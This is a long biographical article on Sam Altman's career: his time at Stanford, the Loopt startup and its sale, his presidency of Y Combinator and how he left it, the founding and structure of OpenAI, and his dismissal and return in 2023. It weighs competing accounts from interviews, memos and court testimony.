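# Sam Altman's career: Stanford, Loopt, Y Combinator and OpenAI

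## How did Altman go from Stanford to founding and selling Loopt?

Sam Altman (born April 22, 1985) is an American entrepreneur and investor, and the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He grew up in the St. Louis area and left Stanford University without a degree in 2005. Since then he has run a phone-location company called Loopt, the startup accelerator Y Combinator, and OpenAI. In outline:

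- 2003–2005: studies computer science at Stanford.
- 2005–2012: co-founds Loopt and runs it until its sale to Green Dot, a seller of prepaid debit cards.
- 2011–2019: works at Y Combinator, first as a part-time partner and from 2014 as president.
- 2015: co-founds OpenAI as a nonprofit. He has been its chief executive since 2019, apart from five days in November 2023, when the board dismissed him and he then returned.
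- 2019: co-founds Tools for Humanity, which scans people's eyes so that they can show online that an account belongs to a unique human being.
- 2021: co-founds AltC, a listed shell company that merged in 2024 with Oklo, a nuclear fission company. He chaired Oklo until April 2025, and has also chaired Helion, which works on nuclear fusion.

Most of these companies grew on venture capital, money that investors put into young private companies in exchange for part ownership. Companies raise it in rounds. A small seed investment pays for a prototype, and larger rounds, called Series A, Series B and so on, pay for staff and growth. Each round usually leaves the founders with a smaller share. Most such companies disappoint, so investors depend on a few that return many times the amount invested. Investors also tend to hold preferred shares, which normally entitle them to their money back before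 founders and employees receive anything from a sale.

A startup accelerator works at the start of this sequence. It gives many young companies a little money and a few months of coaching in exchange for a small share of each.

A company's board of directors has the legal authority to appoint and dismiss its chief executive. Shareholders normally elect the board, and investors who lead a round often ask for a seat. A founder without enough voting shares to choose friendly directors has to keep the board's confidence. OpenAI was unusual. Fortune (2023) explained after Altman's dismissal that a nonprofit governed the business and he owned no equity in it, which weakened his position with a board he had often said could fire him.

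### Sources for his life

Much of what outsiders know about Altman's conduct in private comes from two books and a magazine article. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, published the biography *The Optimist* in 2025. Her version of his 2023 dismissal, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes, draws on insiders' accounts. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, also published in 2025, is a journalist's history of OpenAI that centers on Altman and relies largely on interviews.

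Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published the article, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", in the New Yorker in April 2026, after working on it for more than a year. It is 16,000 words long, according to *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a podcast about the piece. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow and Marantz said they interviewed more than a hundred people close to Altman and spoke with Altman himself more than a dozen times, including for fact-checking. They also obtained memos that OpenAI staff had compiled about him, including papers by Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026).

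Marantz told WNYC Studios that he and Farrow had found many small episodes but no single decisive piece of evidence. Farrow added that Altman's rivals were pushing damaging stories about him, some of which did not hold up when checked. In *OpenAI #16*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of Altman, wrote that the article was mostly fair but tended to make things look suspicious. The article's claims based on the memories of unnamed people are allegations, however many people share them.

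### Stanford

Altman himself is the fullest source on his early years. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman interviewed him for the podcast *Masters of Scale*, and Y Combinator (2018) released the uncut interview. Altman was then president of Y Combinator and was recalling events from 13 years earlier, so his generous account of the accelerator's role calls for some caution.

Altman told Hoffman that he went to college to become a programmer. The dot-com bubble had burst, other students laughed at anyone working on a startup, and he did not want to start one himself. After his first year, he spent the summer doing research in Stanford's computer science department, which he loved. According to a biography from IDR, he worked in the university's AI lab. That summer led to a project that he and two others worked on after class.

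By the spring of 2005 Altman had accepted an internship at Goldman Sachs, which he told Hoffman he was "very ashamed" of. The group already followed the programmer and essayist Paul Graham online, and Graham had just posted an invitation for students who were not excited about their summer jobs to build a company instead. They applied to his new accelerator, Y Combinator, flew out for an interview and received funding. Altman left Stanford that year after two years of study, as Fortune (2023) also reports.

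Altman said the project would never have become a company without Y Combinator. Looking back, he also thought he had been far too nervous about the risk. He argued that a student with no money or reputation who fails at a startup ends up where he started, but two years older.

### A map of friends

The project, first called Radiate and later Loopt, showed people where their friends were on a mobile phone map. The map updated automatically, so users didn't have to type in their locations. They could also message friends nearby or get an alert when one came close. Altman's co-founders were Nick Sivo, a fellow Stanford sophomore, and Alok Deshpande. Altman remembers three people working on the project from the spring, but according to the company's own history, he and Sivo built the first prototype that summer and Deshpande joined later. Two of Altman's childhood friends, Rick and Tom Pernikoff,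 also joined.

In 2005 a small company had no easy way to put such a program on ordinary people's phones. Apple did not open its App Store until July 2008. Until then, the mobile carriers, which sold most American handsets, largely decided which programs those handsets offered. They also held the location data, which Loopt had to buy. The founders therefore needed deals with national carriers to reach a mass of customers, and each deal brought in only one carrier's subscribers. This especially hurt Loopt because a map of friends is of little use to someone whose friends are on another network.

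Boost Mobile, a prepaid phone brand, was the first to sign. It launched Loopt in September 2006 and featured it in commercials with the slogan "Where you at?" Sprint followed in 2007 and Verizon in 2008. The map-data supplier NAVTEQ eventually advertised Loopt as working on several carriers and more than 80 phone models.

In June 2008, Altman demonstrated Loopt's iPhone app on stage at Apple's developer conference. 451 Research's *Rise in social networking deals* called Loopt a surprising highlight of the event, since many people had expected a rival app, Whrrl, to get the slot. It also said Loopt had a few hundred thousand paying customers at the time.

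After its release a month later, the app texted invitations to people in users' address books, apparently without the users realizing it, and recipients who replied STOP kept getting them. Loopt blamed a confusing interface and issued a corrected version within about a week.

### How much Loopt raised, and from whom

Later accounts disagree about who invested in Loopt first, but documents from the period indicate that it was Y Combinator, which took Loopt into its first batch in the summer of 2005. Altman calls Loopt the first company Y Combinator ever funded. One later account instead begins with $5 million from New Enterprise Associates (NEA), a venture capital firm, followed by Sequoia Capital and Y Combinator. The $5 million was the Series A round, and a press release from the carrier years by deCarta, a software supplier to Loopt, attributed it to Sequoia and NEA together. NEA's *Loopt*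 page dates the firm's first investment to 2005.

Sources disagree on how much Loopt raised. In 2007 VentureBeat reported, from a regulatory filing, that Loopt had drawn $8.25 million of a planned $12 million second round. It put the first round at $8 million, not $5 million. A year later 451 Research gave a total of $15 million. On the day of the sale, The Next Web's *Green Dot acquires location-based services company Loopt for $43.4 million in cash* (2012) repeated a total of $17 million from the startup database CrunchBase. That equals a $5 million first round plus a full $12 million second round, so CrunchBase had probably missed later funding.

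Five days after the sale, Primack (2012) reported in *M&A*, Fortune's deal-news column, that Loopt had raised more than $30 million from Y Combinator, NEA and Sequoia. The column wrongly described the terms of the sale as undisclosed, when Green Dot had already published them. But it is a contemporary report by a specialist, and its total fits the earlier figures if Loopt raised at least another $10 million after 2008. The highest total, $39.1 million, comes from Dead Startups' *Loopt*, an unsigned page written long afterward. "More than $30 million" is the safer figure, and it does not exclude the higher one.

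### The dispute over his leadership

In 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that senior employees at Loopt had twice asked the board to remove Altman as chief executive, complaining that he was mismanaging a chaotic company while he pursued side projects. The New Yorker article covered the episode again in 2026. According to published summaries of that article, Altman's supporters replied that the attempts had not been serious. Some of those summaries say the board itself tried to remove him, rather than employees asking it to.

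Loopt was a private company and did not have to publish its board's minutes, so the story depends on what the people involved told reporters. But the directors, who included Greg McAdoo of Sequoia and Mike Ramsay, a founder of the video-recorder company TiVo, clearly left Altman in place as chief executive, and he still held the job on the day of the sale.

Altman has conceded part of the complaint. He told Hoffman that at 18 or 19 he had been "infamously difficult to work with" and had communicated his expectations poorly. He said a founder may want to work a hundred hours a week, but most employees have other lives. He was admitting to inexperience and impatience, but his remarks don't address the charge about side projects or settle whether the employees' appeals were as serious as the Journal reported.

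### The sale to Green Dot

Loopt claimed 4 million registered users in July 2010, a count of everyone who had signed up, whether or not they still used it. By then it was competing with Foursquare, launched in 2009, which rewarded people for announcing their arrival at a bar or shop. Facebook added a similar feature in August 2010. Loopt shifted its focus from the map of friends to listings of local places and events, and then to nearby shopping deals. MIT Technology Review's *Money for the Masses* (2012) described its user base at the end as relatively modest. A story that Reuters carried the day after the sale put the number of daily users at 500.

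Altman later gave Hoffman his own explanation for the disappointment. He said very young founders often let a project gradually become a company, and end up with ten employees and investors' money without ever having asked whether the market could support a large business. He counted this among his own mistakes.

On March 9, 2012, Green Dot (2012) announced that it would buy Loopt for $43.4 million in cash, including about $9.8 million to retain key employees. Green Dot wanted the engineers, the software and several patents on sending location-based marketing messages to phones. Ohanian (2012) reported in *Loopt (YC S05) acquired by Green Dot for $43.4M* that Loopt's 30 employees would become Green Dot's mobile team in Silicon Valley and that Loopt's products would close. Altman told him that Loopt had been working on deals and loyalty offers but had no way to connect them to payments, which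 Green Dot could provide. He gave BetaKit a similar explanation in *Loopt Acquired as Green Dot Prepares for Mobile Payment Battle*. Green Dot (2012) announced the completion of the purchase on April 4.

Excluding the retention pool, the price was about $33.6 million. Loopt's backers as a group roughly recovered their money after seven years if the company had raised a little over $30 million, but lost more than $5 million if it had raised $39.1 million. Venture capitalists would not consider either result a success. But Altman himself received about $5 million from the sale, according to press accounts.

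Sequoia had invested in Loopt and was also an early investor in Green Dot, as Primack noted. Some commentators concluded that Sequoia had arranged the deal to rescue a weak investment, but that is a guess.

Altman went to Green Dot with his team. In March 2013 the company appointed him to its board and described him as its executive vice president for mobile products and strategy, a post he would keep (Green Dot, 2013). He barely mentions that job in his own account of the period. He told Hoffman that he took a partial sabbatical after the sale and spent 2012 and 2013 investing his Loopt money, and some of other people's, in young companies. He said he turned out to be fairly good at investing but did not like it at all, because he missed running a company.

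## What did Altman change at Y Combinator, and how did he leave?

Altman's next full-time job was president of Y Combinator, the accelerator that had taken Loopt into its first batch. Paul Graham, Jessica Livingston, Robert Morris and Trevor Blackwell founded it in 2005. It admits a batch of startups twice a year. By 2019 each company received $150,000 and three months of mentoring (Somerville, 2019, *Sam Altman steps down as president of startup program Y Combinator*). The program leads up to Demo Day, when founders present their companies to invited investors.

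Y Combinator's influence comes from choosing which founders to admit, since its share of each company is too small to give it control. The founders it admits get introductions to investors and can find customers and advice among earlier graduates. Y Combinator (2019) counted more than 4,000 alumni and 1,900 companies, with a combined value of around $150 billion. The president therefore has a say in which young companies investors see first, and knows a large share of Silicon Valley's founders.

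*Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that in that position "at best you can govern" companies you only partly own. He could warn founders that they were making a mistake or hurting the community, but he couldn't give them orders. He considers this good preparation for OpenAI, though some of his former partners remember his leadership less fondly.

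### From part-time partner to president

Altman became a part-time partner in 2011, while he was still running Loopt. Graham had already named him one of the five most interesting startup founders of the past 30 years in 2009, along with Steve Jobs and the founders of Google, according to Entrepreneur's *Meet Y Combinator’s Bold Whiz Kid Boss*. Loopt never had success close to that scale, so Graham was judging Altman himself more than his results.

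On February 21, 2014, Graham announced in *Sam Altman for President* (2014) that Altman would take over Y Combinator from the next batch. Graham had started recruiting him in 2012 and needed more than a year to persuade him. He was handing over mainly because he thought Y Combinator would have to grow and that he was not the best person to manage that. He believed that starting a company was becoming a normal way to work and that there would be many more startups within ten years, so Y Combinator would have to grow in proportion. He and Livingston considered Altman the best suited to the job of everyone they had met in nine years. Graham called him "fearsomely effective and yet fundamentally benevolent", and said he went to Altman for a second opinion on hard problems. Graham would continue to advise startups.

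Y Combinator had funded its best-known successes before Altman became president. In 2013 the technology conference GMIC introduced Graham as a founder of a firm that had funded more than 450 startups, including Airbnb, Dropbox, Stripe and Reddit. Altman had personally invested in Stripe before he became a partner at Y Combinator.

### Larger batches and new units

Altman wanted Y Combinator to fund 1,000 companies a year. When he took over, it had funded just over 500 in nine years, according to This Week in Startups' *Y Combinator's Paul Graham sits down with Jason at LAUNCH Festival 2014* (2014), or about 55 a year. By March 2019 the total was 1,900, which implies about 280 a year under Altman, about five times the earlier average. The comparison somewhat overstates his effect, because Graham's later batches were already much bigger than his first ones.

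The winter 2019 batch, the last of Altman's presidency, had more than 200 companies, chosen from over 12,000 applicants. It was 25% larger than the previous summer's, and Y Combinator had to split Demo Day between two simultaneous stages. Two batches of that size would make a little over 400 companies a year, less than half of Altman's target. The $150 billion valuation is a poor measure of his work, since much of it belonged to companies from Graham's years and most of the newer ones were too young to judge.

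Altman also broadened the kinds of companies that Y Combinator funded. It had mostly backed software and internet businesses, but he sought out "hard technology" companies, which depend on difficult science or engineering, in fields such as energy and biotechnology. He recruited the fusion company Helion, as GeekWire reported, and oversaw an investment of about $120,000 in the fission company Oklo, according to SPACInsider. That amount can fund a small software team for some months but covers almost none of the cost of a reactor, so introductions to larger investors mattered more to such companies.

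In 2015 Y Combinator added YC Continuity, a fund for investing in its companies as they matured, and YC Research, a nonprofit research arm. YC Continuity let the firm buy more shares as later funding rounds reduced its percentage stake. Altman contributed $10 million to YC Research, which by September 2016 supported OpenAI, HARC (a computing research group), a study of basic income and a project on cities.

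That month, Altman announced in *YC Changes* (2016) that he would become president of YC Group, which covered all of these units, and would concentrate on starting new ones. Michael Seibel, a founder of the company that became the video-streaming site Twitch, took charge of the accelerator itself, so he deserves part of the credit for its later growth. Altman also replaced a small program for remote startups with a free online course, Startup School, and said he would teach it. In 2018, 10,500 companies took part, and 30% of the winter 2019 batch came from the course.

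### Reddit and Hydrazine Capital

Altman was also involved with Reddit, the discussion site whose founders had been in Loopt's batch. In 2014 he was its chief executive for eight days after Yishan Wong resigned. He invested in the company that year and again in 2015 and 2021. In July 2015 he announced the return of its co-founder Steve Huffman as chief executive, and he stayed on the board until 2022. Shortly before Reddit listed its shares in 2024, he was its third-largest shareholder, with around 9%.

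His investment firm, Hydrazine Capital, was more closely connected to Y Combinator, because Altman invested about three quarters of its first fund in Y Combinator companies. He had co-founded the firm in April 2012, a month after Loopt's sale was announced. He put a large part of his $5 million from Loopt into the $21 million fund, but most of the money came from Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder and venture capitalist.

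This arrangement gave him a personal interest in companies he helped select and advise. He could learn which ones were doing well before most outside investors did. By 2018, according to the New Yorker article, several partners had complained to Graham that Altman was using his position to get priority in investments.

It was not unusual for partners to invest in the startups. On January 31, 2014, three weeks before announcing Altman's promotion, Graham used *Recent Posts By Paul Graham* to introduce a new policy on these investments. The partners objected because they believed Altman took advantage of his role. This remains their allegation, but as a president with his own fund, he plainly had the opportunity.

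Hydrazine continued after Altman left Y Combinator. The University of Michigan was the only outside investor in its fourth fund, an official of the university's endowment told Fortune (2023). An OpenAI spokeswoman said Altman spent only a small fraction of his time on investing.

### The chairmanship that disappeared

On March 8, 2019, Y Combinator announced on its blog that Altman was stepping down as president and "transitioning to Chairman of YC" (quoted in Modgil, *Silicon Valley Accelerator Y Combinator’s President Sam Altman to step down*). According to the announcement, he had passed his operational duties to other partners and would have more time for OpenAI, but would still share responsibility for Y Combinator's long-term success.

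Ten weeks later, on May 20, Altman (2019) named Geoff Ralston, a partner for eight years, as the new president. He wrote that he would "remain an advisor" and did not mention a chairmanship. According to the New Yorker, Y Combinator later edited the March post to say that he had left any formal position, then deleted the passage. The later version of the post contains nothing about Altman's role. The magazine dates the original announcement to May, but Reuters reported it on March 8.

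According to IDR's biography, the partners never approved Altman as chairman, and he and Y Combinator ended their relationship in early 2020. The March announcement may still have been an honest description of a plan that fell through.

That explanation does not work for a document from two years later. In March 2021 AltC, the shell company Altman co-founded, filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The biography reproduced in SPACInsider's *AltC Acquisition Corp* describes him as "currently" serving as chairman of Y Combinator's board. Renaissance Capital (2021) repeated the title in its report on the filing. Altman told the New Yorker that he learned of the error only much later. Companies usually ask executives to check their own biographies in a prospectus, so at best he was careless.

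### Competing accounts of why he left

For more than four years, the public explanation was that Altman had left to focus on OpenAI. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed him, the Washington Post reported that Y Combinator had also asked him to leave. Al-Sibai's *This Apparently Wasn’t the First Time Sam Altman Was Dramatically Fired* summarized the story as saying that Graham had fired him.

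The Wall Street Journal then reported that longtime partners had lost faith in Altman as he spent more time at OpenAI, and that the firm's leaders had asked him to resign. Graham told the newspaper that if anyone had "fired" Altman it was Livingston, but he rejected the word because Altman had "agreed immediately". This objection was weak, since someone who agrees to resign when asked has still lost the job at another person's request.

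Graham gave a fuller explanation in May 2024, after Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said on a podcast that Y Combinator had fired Altman. In a statement reprinted in Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man*, Graham wrote that Altman had run both Y Combinator and OpenAI for several years. When OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as its chief executive, Livingston told him that if he was going to work there full-time, Y Combinator should find someone else to run it, and he agreed. Graham said he and Livingston would have been equally happy if Altman had given up OpenAI instead.

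The dates do not quite fit Graham's account. OpenAI announced the subsidiary on March 11, 2019, three days after Y Combinator announced Altman's departure as president. Graham may have meant that Altman told them about the plan privately, or he may have misremembered the order of events.

In April 2026 Farrow and Marantz published a much less friendly account in the New Yorker. They wrote that by 2018 several partners, frustrated with Altman's behavior, had gone to Graham, and that Graham and Livingston then had a frank talk with Altman. Afterward Graham told people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice, while Altman told some partners that he would give up the presidency and become chairman. According to the article, Graham was clear in private that they had removed Altman because the partners mistrusted him, and he once told colleagues that "Sam had been lying to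 us all the time." Farrow and Marantz based this on conversations with several Y Combinator founders and partners, and on materials from the period.

Within days, Graham again denied that he and Livingston had removed Altman over the partners' distrust. He wrote that he kept repeating the denial because he disliked reading false accounts of his own actions. He traced the remark about lying to a conversation after Altman's resignation, when a partner said that he and some others had been unhappy. Graham answered that Altman had assured the founders that the partners were happy, and must have been "either out of touch or lying to us". Graham said that Ralston had later made the same mistaken claim because no president likes to admit to doing the job badly.

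Altman has maintained publicly and in depositions that Y Combinator never fired him. He told the New Yorker that he did not resist leaving.

Graham and the New Yorker agree that the founders raised the matter with Altman, and that he gave up the presidency after they did. Graham also accepts that some partners were unhappy. The dispute over whether Altman was "fired" is partly about what the word means. Graham told the magazine that he and Livingston had no legal power to dismiss anyone and could only "apply moral pressure". But Altman was about to become OpenAI's chief executive, so partners who heard that the founders had pressed him to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI could reasonably have understood this as a request to resign.

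The accounts conflict mainly over why Altman left. Graham says the problem was that Altman had two jobs, which would mean he could have kept Y Combinator by leaving OpenAI. The New Yorker's sources say the reason was the partners' mistrust, in which case giving up OpenAI probably wouldn't have let him stay. The accounts also differ on when Graham learned of the discontent. He recalls a conversation after the resignation, but according to the article, partners had complained to him before it.

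The published announcements give some support to the New Yorker's account of Altman's resistance. He may well have agreed at once to stop being president and then tried to keep a senior role. That would explain why Y Combinator announced a chairmanship, why he called himself an adviser in May, and why the firm later removed the passage. But the announcements don't show whether he had lied to his partners.

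### Y Combinator's stake in OpenAI

Graham is the only person with direct knowledge of the founders' decision who has explained it publicly at length. He also has a financial interest in OpenAI's success, because Y Combinator owns part of the company. In 2026, John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, put the stake at about 0.6%, worth more than $5 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. The percentage comes from one unnamed person who knows several OpenAI investors, so it is only a rough guide.

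Gruber concluded that Graham personally had billions of dollars at stake, but he did not establish how much of Y Combinator's holding belongs to Graham and Livingston. The sum could still be large, and Graham has a reason to avoid damaging OpenAI's chief executive. Any partner who shares in the holding has the same reason, which makes criticism of Altman from those partners somewhat more credible.

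Altman has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator. Fortune (2023) reported that in June 2023 he called it "immaterial" while maintaining that he held no stake in OpenAI. He confirmed the interest under oath in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

Graham's interest does not make his account false. He had already objected to the word "fired" in 2023, and he admits in his version that Altman misinformed him about the partners. Gruber also noticed that the denials were narrow. Graham insisted that he had not removed Altman, but in those replies he did not call him honest or trustworthy.

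## How did Altman come to lead OpenAI, and how has he kept the post?

Altman started OpenAI while he was still president of Y Combinator. On May 25, 2015, he emailed Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, that humanity almost definitely couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in 2014. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

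By November Altman had a plan for a nonprofit called YC AI, with himself, Musk and the machine-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever on its board. Its bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk wanted it to be independent of Y Combinator and thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably work better. OpenAI (2024) published their emails about this in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. The emails are good evidence of what the founders wrote, but OpenAI was defending itself in court and chose which ones to publish.

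### A nonprofit with a billion-dollar pledge

OpenAI announced its formation as a nonprofit research company on December 11, 2015, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs (OpenAI, 2015). Sutskever, the research director, and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, ran the laboratory. Brockman had previously held the same job at the payments company Stripe. According to the New Yorker article, Altman checked in about once a week through 2017.

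Brockman and Sutskever signed the announcement, which warned that human-level AI could do enormous good or damage. They wanted a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. Altman said that year that he was motivated partly by concern about AI safety, including the risk to human survival. He also argued that openness would reduce the danger, because if everyone had powerful AI, many people could counter a few bad actors.

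The announcement said that Altman, Musk, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and other funders had committed $1 billion. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) includes an email in which Musk told them to name a much bigger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless" and promised to cover whatever others did not give. By 2019 the nonprofit had collected about $130 million, which was more than the original target but only about an eighth of the announced sum. Musk gave less than $45 million of it.

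### The contest for control

In 2017 the founders concluded that they would need far more computing power than donations could buy. In July, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that its hardware spending would have to grow exponentially. He thought OpenAI could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, with less than $10 billion of hardware.

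Musk and the others agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm but disagreed about who would control it. Musk asked for a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, and in September 2017 he registered a company for the purpose. OpenAI said in one of its replies to his lawsuit that he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars and believed he deserved majority ownership. Altman also wanted to be chief executive.

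On September 20, Brockman and Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman. They told Musk that his terms would let him become a dictator over AGI if he chose to. They told Altman that they had not "been able to fully trust your judgements throughout this process". They didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and said his stated reasons had changed. They also asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it related to his political goals. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* treats the email as an early sign of the later conflict. It is better evidence than anyone's recollection, since Sutskever wrote it six years before he voted to dismiss Altman. But he and Brockman questioned Altman's motives and did not accuse him of lying.

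"Guys, I've had enough," Musk replied the same day, in an email reproduced in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs for a time. Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, and left the board in February 2018 after the others refused.

When Musk left, OpenAI said that Tesla's growing focus on AI gave him a conflict of interest. It has since said that he left because he could not get control of OpenAI and gave it zero chance of success. The two explanations are compatible, but the first left out the dispute over control.

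Testimony at the 2026 trial supports the claim that Musk sought control. Sutskever testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI, but he also gave evidence damaging to Altman. Altman testified that when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control after he died, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children.

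Musk's exit removed Altman's rival for the top job. According to the New Yorker, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had an informal agreement that Altman would step down if the other two asked. When OpenAI announced its new company on March 11, 2019, it listed Altman as chief executive. He had just stepped down as Y Combinator's president and now worked at OpenAI full-time.

### How the capped-profit company worked

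Altman said OpenAI might need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised" to reach AGI. Investors will risk much larger sums than donors will give, because they might make a profit. Fortune (2019) explained that OpenAI's corporate rivals also had an advantage in computing costs, because many belonged to companies with large cloud-computing businesses. Fortune credited OpenAI with a $1 billion endowment, apparently mistaking the pledge for money received.

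OpenAI (2019) described a structure that was meant to attract investors while keeping the nonprofit in charge:

1. The nonprofit created a partnership, OpenAI LP, and became its general partner, which gave it control. The partnership employed most of the staff, around 100 people in all.
2. Investors and employees became limited partners. They could share in profits but had to accept in writing that OpenAI's charter, its published statement of aims, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake.
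3. Each limited partner's return had a ceiling agreed in advance. For the first round of investors it was 100 times their investment.
4. Any return above the ceilings went to the nonprofit.
5. The nonprofit's board governed the partnership. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

In TechCrunch's example, the cap for someone who invested $10 million would take effect at $1 billion. If that person's share of the profits would otherwise have been $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would receive the other $500 million. Few investments return a hundredfold, so the cap would have cost the first investors nothing unless OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds, and in 2021 Altman said they were down to single-digit multiples.

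Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, but investors could not elect the company's directors, so their support gave Altman no formal protection against a hostile board. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gained more than a million users in five days and made Altman the best-known executive in AI. By October 2023 OpenAI's valuation was about $80 billion.

### Five days in November 2023

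Three directors left the board in 2023, reducing it to six. A majority could remove a director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting, so four votes were enough. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but it had not been feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with him. Events then moved quickly:

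- **Friday, November 17:** Sutskever and three outside directors remove Altman as chief executive and director. The three are Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. They also remove Brockman as chairman, and he resigns from the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive.
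- **Saturday, November 18:** By Sutskever's recollection, the directors hear a proposal to merge with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, which would take over the leadership. The talks soon end.
- **Sunday, November 19:** Altman negotiates at OpenAI's offices, but the board appoints Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of Twitch, instead.
- **Monday, November 20:** Microsoft offers Altman and Brockman jobs in a new AI research team. In a letter, 745 of about 770 OpenAI employees threaten to leave unless the board resigns. Sutskever signs it.
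- **Tuesday, November 21:** The board agrees to bring Altman back.
- **Wednesday, November 29:** Altman formally returns with a new board.

Many accounts date Altman's return to November 22. OpenAI announced the agreement late on November 21 in California, when it was already November 22 on the East Coast. Fortune (2023) describes the crisis as lasting five days, which is right if both November 17 and November 21 count.

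The letter showed that the staff wanted Altman back, but it is weak evidence about his honesty. Most employees had not seen the directors' evidence, and many had money at stake because the crisis threatened a planned share sale at an $86 billion valuation. Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave believable.

According to Sutskever's deposition, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed, and testified that he signed the letter to save the company. The directors still had the legal authority to keep Altman out, but they could have been left governing a company with hardly any staff.

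In messages to the company on November 29, Altman and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, said that Taylor would chair a board with D'Angelo and the economist Larry Summers. Microsoft would have a non-voting observer. Altman did not get a seat at first. He wrote that he had "zero ill will" toward Sutskever and thanked Toner and McCauley for their work on the settlement.

### What the directors held against him

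When OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal, it said Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board's work. The board gave no examples, but Toner gave several on a podcast in May 2024. She said Altman had withheld information about ChatGPT's release and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. She also said two executives had reported "psychological abuse" by him and had provided screenshots.

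In video testimony at the 2026 trial, Toner said that there was no single cause and that the directors had worried about "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

Sutskever had collected much of the evidence. He confirmed in court that he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He sent his 52-page memo only to the three outside directors, because he feared that Altman would find a way to end their discussions if he learned of them. He used a disappearing email because he worried the memo would leak. The New Yorker reported a dossier of about 70 pages, which may have included Sutskever's separate memo on Brockman.

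The deposition also exposed weaknesses in the memo. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. One section accused Altman of lying to her about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about a safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model. Sutskever never asked Kwon about this and did not know whether the review had taken place. His statement that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior came from Murati, who had heard it from a colleague. Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He did have some firsthand knowledge, testifying that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

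Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, also wrote memos about Altman. Farrow and Marantz, quoted by Semafor, described the collected papers as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei competes with Altman, but he and Sutskever had both worked closely with Altman and made similar complaints.

### The law firm's review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary on March 8, 2024, and Altman rejoined the board.

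WilmerHale found that the board had dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances, and that the board's statement had accurately given its reasons. The directors had acted within their powers, but hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

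That phrase means only that the lawyers found the board did not have to dismiss Altman. It leaves open whether the board had good reason to. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, noted that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. According to the New Yorker, OpenAI released no written report. Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, formed the committee that oversaw the review. Sutskever, however, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

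The finding about safety does not necessarily contradict Toner, who complained that Altman had misinformed the board about safety procedures. The directors could have distrusted what he told them without believing that a particular product was dangerous.

Altman rejected the accusations in court on May 12, 2026, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." The evidence shows that the directors and several senior colleagues had stopped trusting him, but it does not prove every lie they alleged.

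### The new company and Musk's lawsuit

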